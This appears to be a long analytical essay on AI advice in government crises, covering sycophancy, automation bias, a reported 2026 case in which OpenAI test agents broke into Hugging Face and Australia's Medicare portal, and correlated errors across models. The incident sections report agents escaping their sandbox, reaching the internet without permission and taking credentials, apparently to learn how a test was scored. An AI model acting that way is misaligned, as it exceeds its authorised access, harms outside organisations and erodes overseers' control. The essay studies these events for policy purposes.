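People also misjudged what had influenced them. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only about 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28% of cases. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." A leader may sincerely say the same and still have formed a first impression from an AI summary.

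The edited summaries were more lopsided than Amazon's real ones, and choosing a bad camera for a friend does little harm. A leader might read more carefully because more depends on the decision. But leaders may also be more tired than most shoppers when they read, especially if it is late at night and they have already read several summaries.

### Why a model may agree with the leader

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and support their views. A model can pick up a leader's opinion from a leading question, an instruction to write "in line with the minister's priorities", or an old speech that an aide pasted in to get the tone right. In ordinary text, writers often follow a stated opinion with an argument for it, so the model tends to write one.

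Training on people's ratings can strengthen a model's habit of agreeing with them. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers and, 60% of the time, choose the one that agrees with them (odds of 3 to 2). Suppose also that a model starts out agreeing half the time and that each of four rounds of training multiplies its odds of agreeing by 1.5. The model would end up agreeing about 84% of the time, even though raters preferred the agreeing answer only 60% of the time.

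People usually fear that such a model will push users further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a March 2026 experiment on this with 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest in shares, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. The suggested opening message told the model which way they leaned.

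On average, 62% of the considerations the models raised supported the participant's leaning, but the chats still moved people away from it. Among people who decided alone, those who had leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. An ordinary chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both sides moving by similar amounts. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

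Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats told people things they had overlooked. Suppose a chat gives an officer who favors escorts five reasons for them and three against. If the officer had already thought of four of the reasons for escorts but none of the reasons against, the chat adds one new reason for escorts and three against, even though most of its content was supportive. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary chat, which fits this explanation.

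In another version, the researchers also told the model to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The share of its considerations that supported the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%. The gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Flattery of this strength didn't make people more extreme, but it removed the moderating effect of the advice.

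The flattering version also raised people's certainty more than the ordinary version did, and it seemed to reduce their errors less, though this second difference was not always statistically significant. A leader who becomes more certain but not more accurate has less reason to ask for another look.

### When staff write the instructions

The two versions of the chatbot differed only in their standing instructions, which participants never saw. Leaders don't normally see the instructions their staff give an AI either. An aide who asks for "a memo that supports the minister's approach" is requesting something close to the flattering version, and may think of this as simply doing the job well.

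The leader also loses the chance to question the model. Participants could ask it what they had missed, and it answered them directly. If an aide talks to the model instead, the aide hears the three arguments against escorts and decides which to put in the memo. Even if the model was balanced, the memo can include only arguments in favor. The aide may also guess the leader's opinion wrongly and tailor the memo to a view the leader doesn't hold.

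The participants had held their leanings privately for only a few minutes, usually with a few dollars at stake at most. A president who promised on television to keep the strait open might need much stronger arguments to change course.

The experiment compared AI advice with no advice, but a leader without AI still has human advisers, and they flatter too. The officials who made the strike videos for President Trump had learned that good news got a better response from his aides. A model given a neutral instruction might raise objections that an ambitious deputy would leave out. The experiment did not compare a sycophantic model with a sycophantic human, so its results apply best to an official who uses an ordinary chatbot personally, and only loosely to a leader who reads a finished memo.

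### Automation bias among officials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily. The civil servants may have been warier than usual, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm in wrongly accusing families of benefit fraud.

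The best-known experiment on national security, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily an error, because some of the advice was good. But the pattern suggests an official who has just started using a chatbot could be easier to sway than either a novice or an expert.

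Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the cadets changed to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%.

These percentages cover both good and bad advice. For wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing.

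But both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the cases in which the AI contradicted them. Some of those cases involved wrong advice, so they rejected an even larger share of the correct advice. Rejecting correct advice was therefore a much more common error than accepting wrong advice, and it can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

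The cadets' training may explain their caution, but so may the timing, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after millions of people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Cadets are also students, not commanders. The test measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because the machine gave no warning, which is the error a missing caveat would cause.

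*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which police followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were supposed to oversee and were free to overrule. US judges, by contrast, often departed from algorithmic advice, but usually made worse decisions when they did. Giving a person the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if that person can't tell good advice from bad.

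Leaders may be less prone to automation bias because the public holds them responsible for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that people who must account for their decisions show less of this bias, and suggests that this matters for elected officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability among the factors that affect how strong the bias is. But when Sheffer and colleagues tested politicians for other biases, reminding them of their accountability had no significant overall effect.

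Much of this research used advice given as a label or a score. A briefing also includes arguments for its advice, which can make the advice harder to judge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI prediction more often when a language model had written an explanation for it. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

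### Whether haste makes people rely on AI more

Researchers often measure reliance as the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first thinks 10 warships are in the strait, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 15, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely.

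In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017) but small. In the warship example, the officer would settle on 14.8 ships without a deadline and 15.4 with one.

Other researchers regard the effect as established. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance, cites seven studies going back to 1993 for the claim that time pressure makes people depend more on outside tools. It then uses that claim to test the measure, which, if valid, should give higher average scores to 20 people who had one hour for a programming task than to another 20 who had four hours.

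The evidence is mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's recommendation when they had more time. One possible reason is that people need time to consider advice that contradicts a decision they have already made, so those in a hurry may keep their first answer.

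Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gave people either ten or seven seconds to answer, but it can't settle whether time pressure changes how people use AI advice. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which had the shorter time limit but also used pictures that showed less of the aircraft. Either difference could have made people less sure of themselves.

If haste does increase reliance on AI, it can lead to better or worse decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with AI support. In the low-stakes group, those who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to accept its help when it was right. Those participants may have trusted themselves more, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused either effect. People who believed more was at stake took longer to decide, which suggests that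 leaders would also slow down if they had time.

Suppose a deadline makes a leader accept ten more of every 100 AI recommendations that contradict the leader's own view, without making the leader any better at choosing which ones. If the AI is right in 80% of such disagreements, eight of the ten extra changes will be good and two will be bad. If it is right in only 40%, four will be good and six will be bad. The AI's past accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis, because crises are often unlike the situations in which it was tested.

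Time pressure also makes it harder for leaders to form their own view first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment, in which people under time pressure decided faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before making a first decision rather than after. It may therefore make sense for a duty officer with three minutes to read the AI's answer first. But if leaders react as the shoppers did, the summary has the most influence when it is read first, and the officer may have no time left to read the cables that could correct it.

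These experiments all put time pressure only on the person making the decision. In a government, the same deadline also affects everyone who handles the text before the leader does. The analyst has no time to reopen the embassy's cable, and the deputy who would normally ask about the attaché approves the memo after reading its first paragraph.

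## What is different when the crisis is about AI

If a deputy doubts a memo about a closed strait, someone can check the embassy cable behind it, because the government owns the cable. An AI crisis is an emergency caused by an AI system or its developer that a government must act on within hours or days. In that case, the original evidence is usually a log on the developer's servers.

A crisis about AI differs from others because the developer holds most of the evidence, the model that drafts the briefing may come from the same company, and the situation may change before an outside team can report. Two incidents in 2026 show how these differences affect what leaders can know. Neither reportedly forced a head of government to decide overnight, but their dates show what a briefing could have contained on a given day.

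### Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, but neither company knew this yet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

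On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its network. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared their evidence. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

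On July 17, nobody could have told a leader who was behind the attack. OpenAI had the evidence but had not connected it with the attack, and Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers but not where the agents came from.

After July 21, outsiders depended mainly on OpenAI for information. OpenAI's first post (2026) left out facts that a government would have wanted before trusting the company's controls. A team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and a June alert had not stopped the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes both details to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The omission may not have been deliberate, because information had also failed to travel upward inside the company. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident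 response had not understood in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline on July 28. Willison (2026) described that timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* while still waiting for more details from OpenAI. Leaders then had a second account of events at Hugging Face, but no second account of events at OpenAI.

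That took until August 26, when two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings. These differed from OpenAI's account in at least one respect. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. For 36 days, an official who repeated OpenAI's explanation in a briefing would have been citing the best source available.

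### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but they did not discuss the incident, according to Guardian Australia reporting cited in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* ("The height of irony").

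OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. That was 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw it on September 11.

In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On September 18, an official sent the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, a written briefing that called the incident "low impact". It said nothing so far showed that anyone had accessed, changed or deleted "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data".

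The two statements are very similar, but the second omits OpenAI's review, so a minister could take it for the government's own finding. It also adds "data" to the list, although OpenAI had written that the model read parts of internal files and settings. The official may have meant only patients' data. That same day, the agency's security staff were still checking their logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email left out.

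OpenAI later changed its account, acknowledging in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia, though no individual patient records. The minister's briefing was therefore wrong about the credentials, and comparing it with the email would not have revealed the error.

The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22 (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026).

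The table shows who could have told a leader what had happened during each period.

| Incident and dates | Length | Who could have told a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 13 to 20 | 7 days | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| Hugging Face, July 21 to 28 | 7 days | Mainly OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, July 28 to August 26 | 29 days | Each company about its own systems |
| Medicare, June 18 to August 12 | Up to 55 days | Nobody, until OpenAI reviewed its records |
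| Medicare, August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | Only OpenAI, which had not told the government |
| Medicare, September 10 to 22 | 12 days | OpenAI, with partial checks by the government |

Even the shortest of these periods is more than three times as long as a 48-hour deadline.

### Outside checks arrive late

A true statement about an AI system can also become outdated within days. On July 5, OpenAI took a server offline because agents had gained control of it, and by July 6 it had blocked the weaknesses they had used. An official could have accurately told a minister this that evening. By July 8, agents had reached the internet through a different, previously unknown weakness.

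The outside researchers first arrived at OpenAI on July 29. By then, the company had stopped the tests and shut down the model that did most of the hacking. This was a sensible response, but it meant the researchers had to reconstruct events from records. They spent six days there between July 29 and August 16, and their report covers events only up to July 13.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, could remove non-public information, and commented on the draft. METR then made changes, including to emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It writes that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

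OpenAI also had a say over another outside report. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

The Hugging Face investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A minister deciding whether to let a company continue would want answers to these questions. METR has suggested, according to The Decoder, that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts sooner, but the developer would still need to open its records.

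### When the company's own model drafts the briefing

A staff member summarizing an incident at OpenAI may well use an OpenAI model, since ChatGPT is one of the few chatbots on the Pentagon's portal. Nobody has reported this happening with either incident, but AI did help process the evidence before it reached governments.

OpenAI is using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. METR had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable". These were presumably OpenAI models, since METR was using OpenAI's credits. OpenAI's legal and security teams also used AI to write parts of the email to Services Australia, according to Antena 3 and TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya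 hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili yapay zeka ile*, both relaying Guardian Australia. People reviewed the final text. Neither article names the AI tool.

A developer's model could therefore search the logs, help write an email based on them, and then summarize that email for a minister. If the model overlooked a log entry, the entry would be missing from both the email and the summary.

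The developer's choices about how to train the model could make it favor the company, even if nobody intends that. Models' preference for AI-related options might also make them less likely to recommend halting AI work, though none of these studies tested that. But even an unbiased model would tend to repeat the developer's account early in a crisis, because the developer wrote most of the documents it has to summarize. In the week after July 21, almost all public information about what had happened inside OpenAI came from OpenAI.

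An office could use a rival company's model instead, but the rival also has a stake because it may gain customers if OpenAI looks careless. Using several models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Two accurate briefings for a 48-hour decision

In an invented case, a developer tells a government at 8 a.m. on Monday that one of its AI agents escaped from a test over the weekend and broke into three outside organizations, including a power company in an allied country. The break-ins lasted 11 hours. The developer has closed the route the agent used and has found no other break-ins in the 40% of its logs it has checked. Four of its five investigators think the problem is over, but the fifth has found a log entry that nobody can explain.

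The developer is training a new model in the same data center. At 8 a.m. on Wednesday, the run will enter a stage in which agents use the internet, under new controls that no outsider has tested. The government can halt the run, isolate the data center from all networks, warn allies or wait. A halt would cost the developer $6 million a day, but the developer could resume the run later from a saved copy. The government's own experts will finish checking the logs on Saturday.

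Each of the right-hand columns below, read from top to bottom, is a complete briefing. The rows mark the points where the two part.

| Point | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The incident | An AI agent left a test and accessed three outside organizations. The developer has closed the route. | An AI agent broke into three outside organizations. The break-ins lasted 11 hours. |
| 2. The victims | One of the organizations is abroad. | One is a power company in an allied country. |
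| 3. The evidence | The developer has found no evidence of other break-ins. | The developer has checked 40% of its logs and found no other break-ins in that part. |
| 4. Disagreement | Most of its investigators think the problem is over. | One of its five investigators has found a log entry that nobody can explain. |
| 5. Waiting | Training will continue under new controls. | On Wednesday, agents will get internet access under controls that no outsider has tested. |
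| 6. Halting | A halt would cost the developer $6 million a day. | The developer could resume a halted run from a saved copy. |
| 7. Advice | Wait for the government's own check on Saturday. | Halt the run until the government's own check on Saturday. |

Neither briefing recommends isolating the data center, because that would also cut off a hospital booking system. Every factual statement in both briefings is true.

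The third point alone can reverse the decision. Suppose the leader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the logs contain another break-in, and will halt the run if the chance is above 10%. If there is one, a check of 40% of the logs will miss it 60% of the time. After a check that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) = 0.20

A leader who reads Briefing B therefore still sees a 20% chance and halts the run. Briefing A leaves out what share of the logs the developer has checked. If a leader with the same tolerance for risk reads Briefing A and assumes 95%, the same formula gives about 2%, and the leader waits.

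The reader of Briefing A has little reason to think of warning allies, because the briefing doesn't mention that the victim abroad is an ally's power company. Waiting sounds like leaving things as they are, but on Wednesday the agents will have internet access that they don't have on Monday. Both briefings cite Saturday's check, one as a reason to wait and the other as a reason to halt.

Briefing B is no more neutral than Briefing A. It leaves out the closed route, the cost of a halt, and the four investigators who think the problem is over. If the strange log entry turns out to be harmless, the developer will have lost about $18 million by Saturday for nothing, and the next company with an escaped agent may wait longer before calling the government.

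### Error, interest or something else

Briefing A would look the same to the leader whether it resulted from haste or from a wish to protect the developer.

Ordinary error explains the football match that Copilot invented, and it probably explains how OpenAI's review disappeared from the Australian minister's briefing. Someone shortening an email can drop the words "our review found" without any motive.

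A developer with a stake in the crisis has influenced the flow of information. People at OpenAI decided when to tell Australia and had a say in what outside investigators published. It is less clear whether they delayed to protect the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Nobody has documented a case of a developer's model slanting a government briefing in the developer's favor, so that possibility remains conjecture.

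It is also conjecture that a model might slant a briefing to serve aims of its own.

A one-sided briefing doesn't prove that anyone had a motive. In the invented case, all seven differences make Briefing A more reassuring, but a hurried official with no connection to the developer could easily write it. Summaries tend to lose caveats, and in a company's notice that it has solved a problem, the caveats are mostly the worrying parts, so the slips aren't independent and tend to reassure. If they were independent and equally likely to reassure or alarm, all seven would reassure only about once in 128 times.

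### Why leaders still need the developer

Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, and shutting them out would leave leaders worse informed. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI also told the agency about the weakness its agent had found so the agency could deal with it. METR could read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI provided them. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and let them run more experiments, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. In the invented case, the developer's staff are the people most likely to find out what the strange log entry means before Wednesday.

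This is a good reason to question the developer early and in detail, but not to base the briefing on its account alone. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face's systems until after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. The companies found the connection only by combining their information.

Governments have limited means to demand such information. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Chorev and Predd argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that policymakers should prepare for AI crises because they rarely choose which events they face.

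Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Earlier notice would give governments more time to act, but the developer would have read less of its logs by then, so a statement that it had found "no evidence" of further harm would be less reliable than it was in September.

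## Whether cheap AI analysis gives leaders a real second opinion

A minister whose only information about an AI incident comes from the developer will want a second opinion. A second opinion is a separate analysis of the same decision, made without relying on the first. Getting one used to require a second team, which few governments can spare in an emergency. An aide with a language model can now produce another briefing within minutes.

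### The hopeful case

Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how society could handle advanced AI, is a leading advocate of such tools. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people understand fast-changing situations. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "deep briefing" tool that would almost instantly compile a decision brief that now takes teams of analysts days. The tool would look for precedents, identify who has a stake in the decision, test each option for weak points, mark how certain each claim is and present the main trade-offs in several ways. The leader could also change an assumption, such as the date the navy will leave the strait, and rerun the analysis.

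People with few analysts might gain the most. A companion piece on strategic awareness, also among Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), describes a future in which everyone has "instant access to professional-grade political analysis". That would reduce the advantage that intelligence agencies and large organizations have over others. An opposition party with three researchers could publish its own option list on the day the government announces its decision. A small state could examine an ally's case for joint escorts instead of taking it on trust.

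After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, Tufts University professor Alex de Waal asked Claude for a 2,000-word memo, written as if from the national security advisor to the president, on the possible outcomes of such an attack. Claude was to use only public material from February 26, 2026 or earlier. It wrote the memo in about four minutes, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* The memo gave a 10 to 15% chance of a rapid Iranian collapse, 40 to 50% of a long regional war and 35 to 45% of a stalemate with hardliners in control. It also included a warning that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

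De Waal asked for risks and ways Iran might retaliate but not for benefits, which may partly explain the gloomy result. He checked the dates of the sources, but he already knew about the attack when he wrote the request. The memo is good evidence that AI can now produce a readable contrary view in minutes. But De Waal doesn't know what advice President Trump received, so he can't show that the memo was better.

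Staff can also tell a model to argue against the first briefing. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop in which experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI adviser could counter groupthink by challenging the preferred strategy and adding options, but could worsen it if people came to see the adviser as all-knowing.

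A critique of this kind is useful, but it isn't strictly a second opinion. The model has to read the first memo to critique it, so it usually adopts the memo's facts and often its list of options.

Forethought offers designs, not test results, and acknowledges the obstacles. The *Design Sketches* on deep briefing note that models give good standard advice in standard situations but do worse when the details matter, and details matter in most crises.

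### Why a different aim helps more than a second drafter

In the agenda-setter example, the leader's ideal is 40 and doing nothing leads to 10, so a drafter who wants 80 proposes 70. A second drafter who also wants 80 has no reason to propose less. A leader who consults both gets two memos recommending 70 and may feel more confident in that choice.

A second drafter who wants 0 would offer 11, which misses the leader's ideal by 29 points, compared with 30 for the first drafter's offer. The first drafter then has to come down to 68 to win, the second goes up to 13, and so on until both offer 40, where neither can get a result they prefer by changing their offer, even though neither wants 40.

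| What the second drafter wants | What the leader ends up with |
|---|---|
| 80 or more | 70 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 40 or less | 40 |

A second drafter with the same general leaning as the first can still help if it is more moderate. If the two are on opposite sides of the leader, how extreme the second one is makes no difference.

All this assumes that both drafters know what the leader wants and have time to respond to each other. If the deadline arrives after one round, the leader has to choose between 70 and 11, which is hardly better than choosing between 70 and doing nothing. A critic who attacks the first proposal without offering a counterproposal helps even less, because a leader who is persuaded to reject 70 gets 10, which is just as far from 40.

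Competition also helps when the leader depends on advisers for facts. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's theory of advice from self-interested experts to two experts whom the leader consults in turn. In their model, the leader always gains from consulting both experts instead of just one if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way.

Two language models that both tend to propose 70, even if rival companies built them, have the same effect as two drafters who both want 80.

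### What several opinions are worth

Suppose five advisers estimate how many warships are in the strait, and the leader takes the average. If one estimates too high and another too low, their errors partly cancel. But if all five relied on the same blurred photograph, they probably err in the same direction, and averaging helps little.

Statisticians measure this with the error correlation r, which is 0 if the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how many independent opinions a group of n overlapping ones is worth:

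effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each estimate has an error variance of s², the average of n estimates with pairwise correlation r has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of k independent estimates has a variance of s² / k. Setting these variances equal and solving for k gives the formula for the effective number. *The Universe of Universes* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of language models.

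Five opinions whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent opinions, or 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6). If each adviser's estimate is typically off by 10 ships, the average of five independent estimates is off by about 4.5, but with a correlation of 0.6 it is off by about 8.2.

| Error correlation | Two opinions | Five opinions | Twenty opinions | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
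| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand models are worth less than two independent advisers. Cheap analysis lets staff add more opinions (moving right in the table), but they would gain far more from less correlated opinions (moving up).

The formula assumes that the opinions are numbers, that the leader takes a simple average, that all advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every model overestimates by 10 ships, the average will too, however many models there are. The formula measures only how much an opinion improves an estimate's accuracy, so a second memo that adds almost nothing by this measure may still include a caveat that the first one left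 out.

Correlation also affects what a leader should conclude when two advisers agree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about whether the navy is exercising or preparing a blockade. If their errors are independent and they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are right only 84% of the time when they agree, so the second opinion adds little. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, whether or not their errors are correlated, and the leader's confidence should fall from 80% to 50%. Correlated advisers disagree less often (13% of the time instead of 32%), but a leader should take their disagreements just as seriously.

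### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced 33% agreement. On another set, answered by 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

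These are rates of agreement, and the formula needs a correlation, which another of their tests provides. In that test, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that may come from the researchers' own ratings, because an odd rating would make all the models appear wrong together.

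More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An office that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore get better but less independent opinions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a group of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mix of questions was 0.46 between models from different companies and 0.53 between models from the same company. In another test, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, while answers from six different models of similar quality had a correlation of 0.42.

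*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates, so it is closer to the warship example. The average error correlation among 15 small models was 0.83, but a few questions with enormous answers inflated that figure. Measures that limit the influence of those questions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

| Comparison | Error correlation | What five opinions are worth |
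|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Small models, numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Different companies, résumé ratings (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Same company, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Different companies, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Six models of similar quality (Chen) | 0.42 | 1.9 |

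The last column is only a rough guide, especially for Chen's tests, which scored answers as right or wrong instead of averaging them. Models that interpret images seem to overlap as well. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which uses a different method, found that 17 such models from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). Calculations based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

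The format of the question mattered too. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each of them right. When Chen removed the answer choices, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With dozens of models picking from a list of answers, at least one usually guesses correctly. A request for advice on a crisis is more like the questions without answer choices.

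A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen tested every possible group of three from the 15 models and found that, on hard questions, a group's vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member. A staff member who tells the minister that "four out of five models recommend escorts" is reporting this kind of vote.

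None of these studies measured how strongly human advisers' errors correlate on the same questions. Five officials who attended the same schools and read the same cables also share errors, perhaps as many as five models do. The questions were about exams, jobs and mathematics, not foreign governments, so the figures may be quite different for briefings.

### What a different company, instruction or document adds

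Asking another company's model is better than asking the same model again. By the formula, two answers from one model in Chen's test count as 1.1 opinions, and answers from two similar models count as 1.4. But most of the gain seems to come from using any different model, because models from the same company overlapped only slightly more than models from different companies. That difference was also small in Kim and colleagues' data, and in the résumé test it could be due to chance.

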